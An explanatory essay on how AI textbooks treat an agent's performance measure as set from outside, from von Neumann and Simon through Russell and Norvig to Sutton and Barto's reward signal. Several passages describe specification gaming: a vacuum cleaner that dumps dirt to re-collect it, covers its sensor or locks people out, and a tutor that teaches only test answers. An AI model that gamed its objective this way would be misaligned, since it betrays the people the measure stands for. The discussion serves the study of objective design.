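# The externally supplied performance measure in rational-agent AI textbooks

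## Rational agents and the objectives given to them, before 1995

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a thermostat or a chess program. A rational agent takes the action with the best prospects, given what it has observed and what it knows. Judging which prospects are best requires a standard. Russell and Norvig (1995) call this standard the performance measure and say that an outside authority sets it, in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the field's most widely used textbook.

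The practice of supplying an agent's performance measure from outside has roots in economics and engineering that go back well before Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, expressed the measure as a reward signal, a number that the agent receives after each step. In the textbook's fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig dropped the assumption that people can give a machine a fixed and known objective.

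A utility function gives each possible outcome of an action a number, and the action's expected utility is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. An agent usually has to act before it knows how things will turn out, so it can compare actions by their expected utility and choose the highest. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle 1992), a survey for AI researchers, gives the example of an action that leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9, which has an expected utility of 6.8. A utility function, in its original sense, describes the preferences of whoever is deciding. A performance measure can have the same mathematical form, but it is the standard by which someone outside the agent scores how well things went. This is usually the designer, the person or organisation that builds the agent and sets its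 objective, which is the general word for what a system's builders mean it to achieve.

Two questions about any such objective are where it comes from and whether it is complete. "Complete" has two senses, and an objective can easily be complete in one but not the other. An objective provides a complete ranking if, for every pair of possible outcomes, it ranks one as better or the two as equal. It has complete coverage if it includes everything the people concerned care about. Duration in minutes, for example, provides a complete ranking of taxi rides but not complete coverage, because it omits the passenger's safety.

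### A taxi with two routes

Suppose an automated taxi can take either of two routes to the same address. It knows the travel times and the crash risks exactly.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Chance of a crash | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Score, counting minutes only | -20 | -25 |
| Score, with a crash costing 1,000,000 points | -30 | -26 |

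If the designer scores the taxi by minutes alone, route A scores 5 points higher than route B. If the designer also subtracts a million points for a crash, route A's 1-in-100,000 crash risk lowers its expected score by 10 points and route B's smaller risk lowers its score by 1, so route B scores 4 points higher. The rational choice changes because the objective does, even though the roads and the taxi's knowledge of them stay the same.

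Route A saves five minutes but adds nine chances in a million of a crash, so the two routes tie when the penalty for a crash is about 556,000 points. If the designer sets the penalty at 500,000, the taxi rationally takes Route A, even though it is riskier. If that penalty were wrong, more computation or better maps would not help the taxi correct it.

### Utility as the decider's own

So where should the million come from? In the decision theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), it would come from the passenger. They started from a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning packages of outcomes with stated probabilities, and worked out what those preferences must be like for one set of numbers to represent them. Later textbooks usually list four conditions:

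- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B for certain.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles otherwise lead to the same thing.

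Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. For example, scoring the taxi in seconds instead of minutes, and multiplying the crash penalty by 60 to match, would not change any decision.

The million points for a crash summarise a choice that the passenger would make between safety and time. If an extra 1 in 200,000 chance of a crash would exactly cancel the benefit of arriving five minutes sooner, then a crash is as bad for the passenger as losing 200,000 times five minutes, or a million minutes. The number does not explain the choice or measure an inner quantity of pleasure. Jeremy Bentham had treated utility as pleasure minus pain, but Doyle recounts that economists abandoned that psychology because explaining everyday actions with it required some rather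 exotic pleasures and pains.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) also derived the probabilities from preferences. Frank Ramsey had shown in the 1920s how this could work. His method starts from a proposition whose truth makes no difference to how good the world is. If a person betting on that proposition does not mind whether the better prize comes when it is true or when it is false, their degree of belief in it must be one half. Their other beliefs and values can then be derived from this.

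For von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, the objective comes from the decider. This also solves much of the coverage problem, because anything that affects the passenger's choices also affects the utilities derived from them. A pedestrian's safety counts only as far as the passenger cares about pedestrians. The demanding assumption is that the decider can rank all the options. A real passenger may have no settled view on how to weigh a crash against minutes of travel time.

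### Costs that belong to a client

Engineers were meanwhile using the same mathematics with a different owner. In optimal control, which designs controllers for physical systems, an engineer writes down a cost function and computes the control rule that keeps the total cost lowest. One common form adds up, over time, the squared distance of the system from its target and the squared effort of the controller:

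$$J = \sum_t \left( x_t^2 + r\,u_t^2 \right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the distance from the target at time $t$, $u_t$ is the effort, and $r$ is the weight on effort. The weight depends on what the client pays for fuel and how much the client minds a deviation, so it can't be read off the machinery, and the controller doesn't choose it. Operations research handled schedules and stock levels for organisations in the same way.

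Decision analysis, a consulting profession that emerged in the 1960s, applied Savage's theory to clients' decisions. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz describe large corporations using it routinely for scheduling, capital expansion and research decisions. An analyst would break a hard judgment into simpler ones about probabilities and relative preferences, then compute which option had the highest expected utility. Practitioners found early on that the recommendation was less valuable to clients than understanding why one option came out ahead and which assumptions the result depended on. To gain that understanding, clients usually had to be closely involved in building the model.

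Because the client is involved, they can notice that they left something out when the recommendation looks wrong, and say so before anyone acts. *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Doyle and Thomason, 1999) describes a client, Aethelred, who tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. His statement reflects a mix of beliefs and preferences, including a growing unease about his health, and the stated goal captures only part of it. A good adviser would plan from the goal but also be willing to challenge it.

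### Ends that reason cannot supply

Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who became one of the founders of AI, gave the main philosophical argument for treating objectives as given. *Administrative Behavior* (1947) separates the factual premises of a decision from its value premises. Evidence can show that a factual premise is false but not that a final value is, so an administrator's ultimate ends have to come from outside administrative science. In a public agency, they come from the legislature. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, an introduction to the book, quotes Simon's remark that if human rationality had no limits, the theory of administration would shrink to the single precept of choosing the available alternative that achieves your goals most completely. This precept assumes that the goals are already set. Simon still held this position decades later in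 *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), which calls reason "wholly instrumental" and adds that "at best it can tell us how to get there", in a passage that Smus quotes in a blog review.

On an older view, choosing means to given ends is only half of rationality. Lutz (1994), in *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, argues that for Aristotle and his followers a fully rational person also had to select the end with the guidance of practical wisdom, and that reason was reduced to reckoning only with Hobbes and Hume. Aristotle also wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends, so his work can be cited for either view. The dispute may matter less to an engineer, because a program needs an objective from somewhere whether or not reason could in principle have chosen it. But Simon's argument concerns only where ends come from. It doesn't show that they are fully specified from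 the start, and Simon did not think they were. Daston (2015), in *Simon and the Sirens*, lists "perfectly ordered utility preferences" among the assumptions of mainstream economics that Simon came to regard as fantasy. In his alternative, satisficing, a decision-maker searches until some option is good enough, which requires a threshold rather than a full ranking.

Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator, also treated goals as given in his theory of AI. Newell (1980) proposed describing an intelligent system by its knowledge and goals, without reference to its program, in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (republished as a journal article in 1982). An agent described this way has a body that can act, knowledge, and a set of goals. Under the principle of rationality, the one law governing its behaviour, the agent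 selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. The goals are part of the starting description, and the principle does not generate them. An observer can infer them from behaviour, or a person can state them.

Newell stated explicitly that the principle contains no notion of "best". If the taxi's only goal is to reach the address, the principle selects both routes, since both lead there. If the taxi also has the goal of arriving within 22 minutes, only route A meets both goals. If it has the further goal of not crashing, the principle cannot select either route, because neither is certain to avoid a crash. Newell listed the known repairs, including preferences between goals and calculations of expected value, but doubted that any series of them would ever determine an agent's behaviour in every situation. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story of a princess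 who must direct her lover either to a tiger or to marriage with her rival. Even someone who knew everything she knows and wants could not tell which door she would indicate, because her goals may be incompatible.

Decision theorists reply that the princess's choice follows once she is given a utility function. Newell rejected this in a footnote. He argued that such a function assumes a full set of preferences over all combinations of circumstances, and so "actually abandons the enterprise" of explaining action by goals and knowledge. This is a strong objection to utility functions as an account of how people behave, since the assumed ranking already contains the choice it is supposed to explain. It has much less force against someone building a self-driving taxi, who needs the machine to pick a road and isn't trying to explain anyone's behavior.

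### Rational choice as a foundation for AI

By the 1980s some AI researchers wanted to return to the probabilities and utilities of decision theory. Early programs for medical diagnosis had used them, and von Neumann had been a central figure in both decision theory and the development of the computer. The field had then turned to logic and symbols. Henrion and colleagues attribute this turn partly to a perception that decision theory was hopelessly intractable and not expressive enough to capture the structure of human knowledge. As a result, AI paid little attention to preferences.

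Histories of AI's return to rational choice often begin with Jon Doyle. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit his 1983 essay, *What is Rational Psychology?*, with proposing to define AI as the computational study of rational behaviour. That reading is generous, because the essay calls for a mathematical study of all possible minds, rational or irrational, and states outright that rational psychology is not the study of rational agents. It lists utility theory and game theory among the subjects a student of the field should know. Doyle makes a clear case for building on rational choice in his 1992 survey, which argues that economic rationality deserves as large a role in AI as logic. Logic can certify that an inference is sound, but a machine can draw endless sound inferences that are useless, and choosing among them requires some notion of their worth. Doyle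 argues that goals alone do not provide this, because a goal marks what is desired without grading the alternatives. Goals do have the advantage that a short list of them focuses a machine's reasoning in a way that utilities for endless conceivable circumstances do not.

In *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Horvitz, Breese and Henrion made a more practical proposal. They surveyed what decision theory could do for expert systems, programs that reproduce specialist judgment, and pointed to new diagrams of probabilities and decisions that made the calculations more manageable. Preferences had to be reintroduced because probabilities alone aren't enough to choose an action. A medical system can use them to work out which disease is most likely, but to decide whether another test is worth its cost, or which treatment to give, it also needs a measure of how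 bad each outcome would be for the patient.

### What changed when the decider was a machine

An artificial agent makes decisions, like the person in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but it follows an objective that somebody else wrote, as a controller does.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern went from preferences to numbers, but the designer of a taxi has to work in the opposite order. The taxi does not exist yet and has no preferences to start from, so the designer writes the numbers first and builds the behaviour to fit them. The conditions on preference then no longer rule out any choice of numbers. Any function that assigns a number to every outcome gives a complete ranking, and an agent that maximises its expected value meets the other conditions too. Even scoring by minutes alone is consistent. Complete ranking was the hard assumption to make about people, but for the designer it is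 automatic. The hard part is now making sure the numbers cover everything that matters, which was nearly automatic when the utility came from the decider's own preferences.

The objective might also need to cover more people's concerns. Doyle distinguishes an artificial agent's preferences from the system's value to its user and its designer. The user wants patience and convenience, while the designer wants something saleable and easy to maintain. Doyle also mentions bystanders. The agent's preferences may differ from the designer's because of a mistake or a distorting implementation. The designer may also intend the difference, as when one designer builds agents to compete with each other, or the agent may revise its preferences with experience.

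Russell and Subramanian, writing in the year the textbook appeared, place the utility function outside the agent. The function assigns a number to each complete history of the environment and defines the problem that the designer has to solve. The agent's program may contain a copy of the function but need not. In one of their results, a machine has several procedures for choosing an action, each with a known quality and running time, and each second of delay reduces utility by a fixed amount. The best program runs the single procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting the loss from delay. The designer does this calculation once, and the finished machine runs the procedure without representing its quality or the loss from delay.

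Much of the attraction of an external measure is that it lets a designer compare a rule-based program with a neural network on one scale, without settling what goals either one "really" has. It also leaves the designer free to use whatever internal design scores best. But it can't guarantee that it covers everything that matters. The running example is a mail-sorting machine that should sort accurately, reject few letters and avoid jams. A machine that tore one letter in a thousand but still put it in the right bin would lose nothing on those three criteria.

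### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had described this danger a generation earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce nothing its makers did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board according to which weightings had gone with won games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had fixed the list of features and what counted as winning, but could not have foreseen in detail the strategy the program developed.

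Winning at checkers is a safe objective to give a machine, but Wiener describes harmful ones. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner wanted profit, and bottles per day was a proxy, a stated objective that stands in for the intended one. The article's most serious case is a machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

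Wiener compares these machines with the magic of folk tales, which grants exactly what someone asked for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In the article's best-known sentence, Wiener concludes that people who use such a machine should first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not just something that resembles it.

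Wiener's sentence applies only to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete, a condition that quotations often omit. Aethelred's adviser can ask another question, and a company can overrule its analyst, so an incomplete objective does limited harm in these cases. When people cannot interrupt, the first statement of the objective has to be right. Wiener's evidence is thin by later standards. Apart from the checkers program, it consists of fables and imagined cases, which cannot show how often objectives go wrong or how badly. The article also offers no way to check a purpose before switching the machine on.

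## The 1995 textbook definition: a measure set by an outside authority

Russell and Norvig begin their second chapter by saying that a rational agent does the right thing. As a first approximation, they say the right action is the one that makes the agent most successful, which leaves open how and when to judge success. They use the term "performance measure" for the how, and they favour measuring performance over the long run. If a designer scored a cleaning machine only on its first hour, a machine that started fast and then did nothing would score higher than one that worked steadily all day.

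What is rational at any moment then depends on four things:

- the performance measure
- everything the agent has perceived so far (its percept sequence)
- what the agent knows about its environment
- the actions the agent can perform

For every possible percept sequence, an ideal rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score on the performance measure, given the evidence in that sequence and whatever knowledge its designer built in.

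Rationality depends on expected success, not actual success. In the chapter's example, someone crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes them. Crossing was still rational, because nothing they had seen or knew gave warning of the door. A pedestrian with a radar for falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational. However, walking into a busy road without looking is irrational, even for someone who has seen no truck, because looking is an available action that would improve the expected result.

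A rational agent therefore has reason to learn more about the world but not about its purpose, because the definition takes the performance measure as given. The chapter's idea of autonomy has the same limit. An agent is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. A dung beetle lacks this autonomy. If someone takes away the ball of dung it is carrying to plug its nest, it goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway. An autonomous agent would notice the loss and adapt. It can replace its designer's assumptions about the world with what it learns, but it cannot revise the performance measure the designer set.

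### Why the agent doesn't grade itself

Russell and Norvig insist on an objective measure "imposed by some authority", which they identify as "we as outside observers". They reject asking the agent how well it did because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. People, for example, are notorious for sour grapes, deciding that they never wanted what they failed to get.

"Objective" here means independent of the agent's opinion, not correct or acceptable to everyone. The chapter offers three measures for a vacuum cleaner: the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, that amount adjusted for electricity use and noise, and one that gives the highest score to a cleaner that also finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend. The third is a joke, but the definition of rationality works equally well with any of them.

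In the third edition (2009), Russell and Norvig sharpen the argument by pointing out that an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could become perfectly rational just by believing it had performed perfectly. They conclude that the measure should score states of the environment, not states of the agent. If a vacuum cleaner covered its own dirt sensor, it would perceive no dirt, so a score based on its perceptions would be perfect, but a score based on the floor would not change.

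This is a good argument about who should apply the measure, but a weaker one about who should set it. A person can write down a resolution and let a friend judge whether they kept it, so that the standard is their own and the scoring is still honest. Outside observers can also fool themselves, as Wiener's bottle manufacturer did by counting bottles. An outside authority is justified for a vacuum cleaner mostly because the machine exists to serve somebody else.

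### The measure sits in the simulator

The chapter's skeleton agent program receives a percept, updates its memory, chooses the best action, records the choice and returns the action. The skeleton doesn't include the performance measure. Russell and Norvig explain that the measure is applied from outside, and that an agent can often perform well without explicit knowledge of it.

The textbook's example is a calculator's square-root routine, which is slightly awkward because the routine contains a version of its own standard. It keeps improving its guess until the square of the guess is close enough to the input. One of the exercises gives a clearer case. A vacuum cleaner works in a two-by-two grid of squares, at most two of which contain dirt, and a lookup table lists an action for each history of percepts. After some simplification, the table needs at most 1,022 entries. It contains no scores,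 but a vacuum cleaner that follows it can get the best possible score.

The scores are in a separate program, the environment simulator. On each turn it does the following:

1. It gives the agent a percept.
2. It collects the agent's action.
3. It works out the new state of the environment.
4. It passes that state to a performance function, which updates the agent's score.

The simulator returns the scores at the end of the run, and the agent never receives them. The agent has to work from its percepts alone, and because the same programmer often writes both the agent and the simulator, the chapter warns strongly against letting the agent read the simulator's record of the environment.

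A single run isn't enough to judge a design. A chess program built to beat one opponent might exploit that opponent's weaknesses and play badly against everyone else. The designer therefore needs a generator that draws environments with certain probabilities, and the agent's score is its average performance across them.

### The formal version

Russell and Subramanian put this scheme into equations. An agent function $f$ says what the agent does after each percept sequence. Running it in an environment $E$ produces a history, the complete sequence of states that the environment passes through. Their utility function $U$, applied to that history, gives the agent's value in the environment:

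$$V(f, E) = U(\mathit{effects}(f, E))$$

If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, but can give each one a probability $p(E)$, the agent's value is its expected value across the whole set $\mathbf{E}$:

$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(f, E)$$

A perfectly rational agent is the function $f$ for which this sum is largest.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner will work in a small room with probability 0.75 and in a large one with probability 0.25. One design scores 280 in the small room and 260 in the large one, for an expected value of 275. Another scores 290 in the small room but gets lost in the large one and scores -740, for an expected value of 32.5. A designer who tested both only in the small room would pick the wrong one. So the designer supplies the probabilities as well as the utilities, and a mistake in either can lead to a bad choice of agent.

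Two features of the equations bear on the textbook's argument. The function $U$ depends on states of the environment, not the agent's internal states, so an agent can't raise its value by changing its mind about how things went. The expectation uses the designer's probabilities, whereas the textbook's definition uses the agent's own evidence and built-in knowledge. An agent whose designer gave it a false map can still be rational by the textbook's definition, but its value in Russell and Subramanian's sense is lower.

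Russell and Subramanian then point out that no real machine can be perfectly rational in an environment of any complexity, because computing the best action takes time. A chess program that searched until it was certain of the best move would run out of time. They propose bounded optimality instead, which means running the best program that a given machine can run. The utility function stays the same even though the best program may differ from one machine to another.

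### Scoring a vacuum cleaner

The exercises at the end of the 1995 chapter include a numerical performance measure. A vacuum cleaner moves around a grid of squares, some with dirt and some with furniture. It gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums, loses 1 point for each action, and loses 1,000 points if it isn't at its home square when it turns off.

If the cleaner vacuums up three pieces of dirt, goes home and turns itself off, using 20 actions in all, it scores 300 - 20 = 280. If it had turned itself off elsewhere after the same number of actions, it would have scored -720.

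If the vacuum agent could also drop dirt from its bag, it would lose 1 point for dropping a piece, then lose 1 and earn 100 for vacuuming it up again. Each drop-and-clean pair would add 98 points.

| Drop-and-clean pairs | Total actions | Pieces vacuumed up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3 | 280 |
| 1 | 22 | 4 | 378 |
| 10 | 40 | 13 | 1,260 |
| 100 | 220 | 103 | 10,080 |

The floor ends up equally clean in every row. If runs can last forever, no plan is best, because adding one more pair before turning off always raises the score. With a limit of 1,000 actions, the cleaner could fit in 490 pairs and score 48,300.

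In the exercise itself, the cleaner has only five actions: go forward, turn right, turn left, suck up dirt and turn off. It can't drop anything, so this flaw never shows up in the simulator. The reason is a simple identity:

$$\text{dirt vacuumed up} = \text{dirt at the start} + \text{dirt dropped} - \text{dirt left at the end}$$

When nothing can drop dirt, the middle term is zero, so rewarding the machine for dirt vacuumed up (the proxy) is equivalent to penalizing it for dirt left on the floor (the goal). Testing in that simulator could not reveal the difference between the two measures, which appears only when the machine can do something the simulator left out.

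Russell and Norvig knew about the problem. In a footnote nineteen pages before the exercise, they warn that you often get what you ask for, and describe a clever agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning so it can quickly clean it up. They add that you really want to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing the dirt. Measuring cleanliness would mean inspecting every square, and this kind of difficulty is a common reason for using a proxy.

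The third edition measures performance by how clean the floor is. In a world with two squares, the cleaner runs for 1,000 steps and earns a point at each step for every clean square. If both squares start dirty, it can clean the one it is on, move to the other and clean that too. Counting clean squares after each action, it earns 1, 1 and 2 points in the first three steps and 2 in each of the remaining 997, for a total of 1,998.

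Under this measure, a cleaner that could drop dirt would lose a point each time it did so, because one square would be dirty for a step. Cleaning the square would only restore the usual 2 points per step. A cleaner that spent the rest of its life dropping dirt and cleaning it up would do so 498 times and finish with 1,500 points, fewer than if it had left the squares clean.

A small change to the scoring is enough to produce different behaviour again. Russell and Norvig describe a simple cleaner that sucks up dirt when it finds some and otherwise moves to the other square, which is rational under the measure just described. Once both squares are clean, it needlessly shuttles back and forth. If each move loses a point, its total falls to 1,000, while a cleaner that stayed put after finishing would get 1,997. Another measure, from Russell and Norvig's lecture slides as revised by Andrea Roli,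 penalises the agent only when more than $k$ squares are dirty. With $k = 1$, a cleaner could drop dirt on one square and leave it there without penalty.

Scoring clean squares can also reward unwanted behavior. People bring in dirt, so a cleaner that could lock the door would score higher by keeping them out.

### What the definition assumes

The 1995 chapter states some of the definition's assumptions outright, and others follow from how the scoring works.

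| Assumption | Stated or implied? | Basis in the 1995 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| One authority sets the measure | Partly stated | "Some authority" imposes it. That the people behind it agree is implied. |
| The measure comes before the design | Stated | Designers need a "pretty good idea" of the goals or measure before they write the program. |
| Complete ranking | Implied | The simulator gives every run a number, and any two numbers can be compared. |
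| Complete coverage | Implied | A rational agent does "the right thing" only if the measure includes everything that matters. The footnote about dirt describes a failure. |
| No change over time | Implied | The same performance function scores the whole run. |
| No access for the agent | Partly stated | The measure is outside the program. That the agent can't tamper with the scoring is implied. |

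The definition of rationality doesn't strictly need complete coverage. A cleaner that drops dirt to collect points is rational by the exercise's measure. Complete coverage is needed to say that a rational agent also does the right thing, which is how the chapter introduces rationality. The chapter's list of example agents includes an interactive English tutor whose goal is to maximise the student's score on a test. A tutor that taught only the answers to that test could be rational without teaching much English.

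The chapter assumes a single authority, but in its taxi example that authority would have to weigh the interests of different people. The taxi should reach the correct destination safely and comfortably, make a profit, and keep down fuel use, wear, travel time, cost, traffic violations and disturbance to other drivers. Russell and Norvig note that some of these goals conflict and will require trade-offs. The owner gets the profits, the passenger gets the comfort, and the other drivers put up with the disturbance. Somebody has to decide how much disturbance a dollar of profit is worth, and the chapter has no procedure for choosing that person or settling a disagreement.

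The definition can accommodate an agent that is uncertain about people's wishes, even though the measure must be settled first, and this is a strength. Another of the chapter's agents scans online news and shows customers the items that interest them, so it has to learn what each customer likes. Its designer can settle on a measure such as customer interest without knowing what any customer wants, and leave the agent to learn this as a fact about its environment. But to compute the agent's score, someone still needs a way to tell whether an item interested the customer, and counting clicks, for example, again gives only a proxy.

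### The case for an outside measure

The most obvious advantage of an outside measure is that it makes success testable. Anyone with the simulator and the performance function can run an agent and get a score, without relying on the designer's opinion or the agent's report of itself. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) argues that judging a system by its behaviour provides an objective way to evaluate it and avoids poorly understood questions about the human mind. Today's AI benchmarks follow this approach. Molina also describes its main limit, which is that success depends on the task, so the approach gives no general test of which systems are intelligent. Evaluators can combine many benchmarks into one index, but there is no consensus on which tasks to include or how to weight them. Anyone who publishes such an index makes those choices, and so acts as the authority in Russell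 and Norvig's sense.

The definition also doesn't specify how the agent works internally. Besides the freedom this gives designers, Russell and Subramanian value it for treating planning and reasoning as means of finding the right thing to do, and for making room for researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who held that a system could do the right thing without them. In the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Russell and Norvig describe production systems, reactive agents, planners, neural networks and decision-theoretic systems as different ways of representing a function from percept sequences to actions. This neutrality was useful for their stated aim of bringing what was known in AI into a common framework, because a definition that required logical reasoning would have excluded part of the field.

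The third advantage is that engineers can work on methods without first agreeing about goals, much as Simon's administrators took their final values from a legislature. Russell and Norvig point out that an agent with an explicit utility function can choose its actions with an algorithm that works for any utility function. A taxi company owner who decides that the crash penalty is too low can change one number and keep the rest of the software. Others can also see that number, so a regulator can object to a crash penalty of 500,000 points far more easily than to a preference for speed scattered across thousands of driving rules.

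A defender can also argue that the definition correctly places the fault for the dirt-dropping cleaner with the person who wrote the measure, because the cleaner itself chose well. A cleaner that could overrule a bad measure would need a further standard for telling bad measures from good ones, and that standard would have to come from somewhere too. Letting the agent judge its own objective doesn't remove the need for an outside standard, and may only make that standard harder to find.

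This argument is convincing that people have to supply a standard at some point, but it doesn't follow that they can write the whole standard down before the agent starts work, or that they should have no way to correct it afterwards. The definition is also much more helpful for explaining how an agent works than for writing the measure. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig say it takes about a thousand pages to begin to explain how the parts of an agent work, while they give only one sentence of general advice on writing the measure.

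### From an authority to a designer

By the second edition, more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the textbook. Russell and Norvig rewrote every chapter, gave performance measures their own heading in the chapter on agents, and added a section there on agents that learn. The definition was also spreading through lecture courses, sometimes in a reduced form. *Rational agents* (2004), a lecture slide from the National University of Singapore, defines a performance measure as an objective criterion for the success of an agent's behaviour. Its examples for a vacuum cleaner are the amount of dirt cleaned up, time taken, electricity consumed and noise generated. The slide omits the outside authority, so a student who knew only this version might not think to ask who sets the criterion.

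The third edition replaces the outside authority with a designer, who typically devises a measure to suit the circumstances. Russell and Norvig now say that this is not as easy as it sounds. The example of a cleaning agent that games its measure has moved from a footnote into the main text, and the agent now dumps its dirt back on the floor instead of bringing in more. The example comes with a general rule that designers should base the measure on what they actually want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave.

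Vacuuming up dirt is a behaviour, while a clean floor is a state of the environment. If designers reward a behaviour, they can get more of it than they can use. The rule is good advice and explains why the clean-square measure succeeds where the exercise's measure fails, but it doesn't help with every proxy. The third edition's examples still include the English tutor, whose measure is still the student's test score. That score is a state of the environment, so it satisfies the rule as worded, but it may not be what anyone wants from an English lesson.

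The third edition also raises a problem with adding up points over time. In a room of ten squares, a cleaner that keeps five of them clean for 1,000 steps gets 5,000 points. So does one that keeps all ten clean for 500 steps, then stops and leaves the whole room dirty. Russell and Norvig call the choice between steady mediocrity and bursts of effort a deep philosophical question, and compare it with the choice between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some people have plenty and others are very poor. They leave the answer to the reader, but a designer who simply adds up the points is treating the two cleaners as equally good.

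### The agent's own copy

In an exercise in the first edition, students have to explain the difference between a performance measure and a utility function. The chapter makes this harder than it should be, because the standard later sounds like the agent's own. Russell and Norvig first insist on an outside measure, but then say that a more general performance measure should compare states of the world by how happy they would make the agent, and they define utility as a degree of happiness.

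The third edition explains this more clearly. An agent's utility function is essentially "an internalization of the performance measure", and an agent that maximises it will be rational by the outside measure if the two agree. The measure may fail to capture what people want, and the agent's utility function may also fail to match the measure. Suppose the designer of the vacuum cleaner forgets to include the penalty for ending away from home in the agent's utility function. The cleaner can then vacuum up its three pieces and turn itself off on the spot after 15 actions. Under its utility function, this scores 285 points, compared with 280 for going home first, but under the outside measure it scores -715.

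Poole and Mackworth's rival textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, starts from the agent's preferences instead. The first edition (2010) describes agents as acting to get better outcomes "for themselves", but its examples fit this phrase poorly. One is an agent that wants to get its owner a cup of coffee, which benefits the owner. Another is a doctor, and only some of the doctor's concerns are self-interested. They include the patient's suffering, life expectancy and quality of life, the costs to the patient, the doctor and society, and whether the decision would stand up in a lawsuit.

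In the second edition (2017), Poole and Mackworth drop "for themselves" and say that agents normally act to have better outcomes. Sam replaces the owner in the coffee example, and the agent's goal is a state in which Sam has coffee. The new wording fits the examples better, but it no longer says whose judgement makes an outcome better. That question may be less pressing for Poole and Mackworth than for Russell and Norvig, because Poole and Mackworth's idea of an agent is broad enough to include dogs, worms, lamps, wind and gravity. They call an agent purposive if it has preferences and acts on them, and they treat this description as a modelling assumption. Describing a dog as having preferences, for example, is useful for some applications and not for others. Someone who builds a coffee robot can describe it as preferring that Sam has coffee without supposing that the robot wants anything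 for itself. That description doesn't specify who gave the robot the preference or whether Sam had any say in it.

### A fixed standard for agents that learn

An agent that learns from experience needs information about how well it is doing. In the third edition, this comes from a component called the critic, which compares what happens with a fixed performance standard and passes feedback to the part of the agent that learns. Russell and Norvig explain that percepts alone aren't enough. A chess program might perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a standard to identify this as a good result.

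Although the critic is part of the agent, Russell and Norvig say to think of the standard as lying outside the agent altogether, because the agent must not change it to suit its own behaviour. They state explicitly here what the 1995 chapter implied, that the standard stays the same over time and the agent can't alter it.

Russell and Norvig give the example of a taxi whose passengers leave no tip after a rough ride. The missing tip is only a percept until the performance standard defines it as a loss. The taxi can then learn that violent manoeuvres lower its score, even though nobody wrote a rule about them. The standard thus defines part of what the agent perceives as a reward or a penalty, and they suggest that pain and hunger work similarly in animals.

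## How reinforcement learning turned the measure into a reward signal

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 1998), which became the standard textbook on trial-and-error learning, appeared three years after Russell and Norvig's textbook. Reward, like a performance measure, comes from outside the agent, but the agent also receives it, and it changes what the agent does next.

### The loop and the return

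At each step $t$, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and chooses an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and enters a new state, $S_{t+1}$. Both can depend on chance as well as on the agent's action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy based on experience. The agent has to try actions and compare the results, because nobody tells it which action would have been right.

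The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the total reward over time. For a task that ends, such as a game, the return can be a plain sum. If a task has no end, the sum could be infinite, so Sutton and Barto usually shrink later rewards by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10.

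An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the second edition of Sutton and Barto's book (2018), has five rewards of -1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The returns are quickest to calculate backwards, because each one equals the next reward plus half of the return that follows it. They are 2, 4, 8, 6 and finally 2 for the whole sequence. The first step has a negative reward, but it is still worth taking if the alternative is to do nothing and receive no reward.

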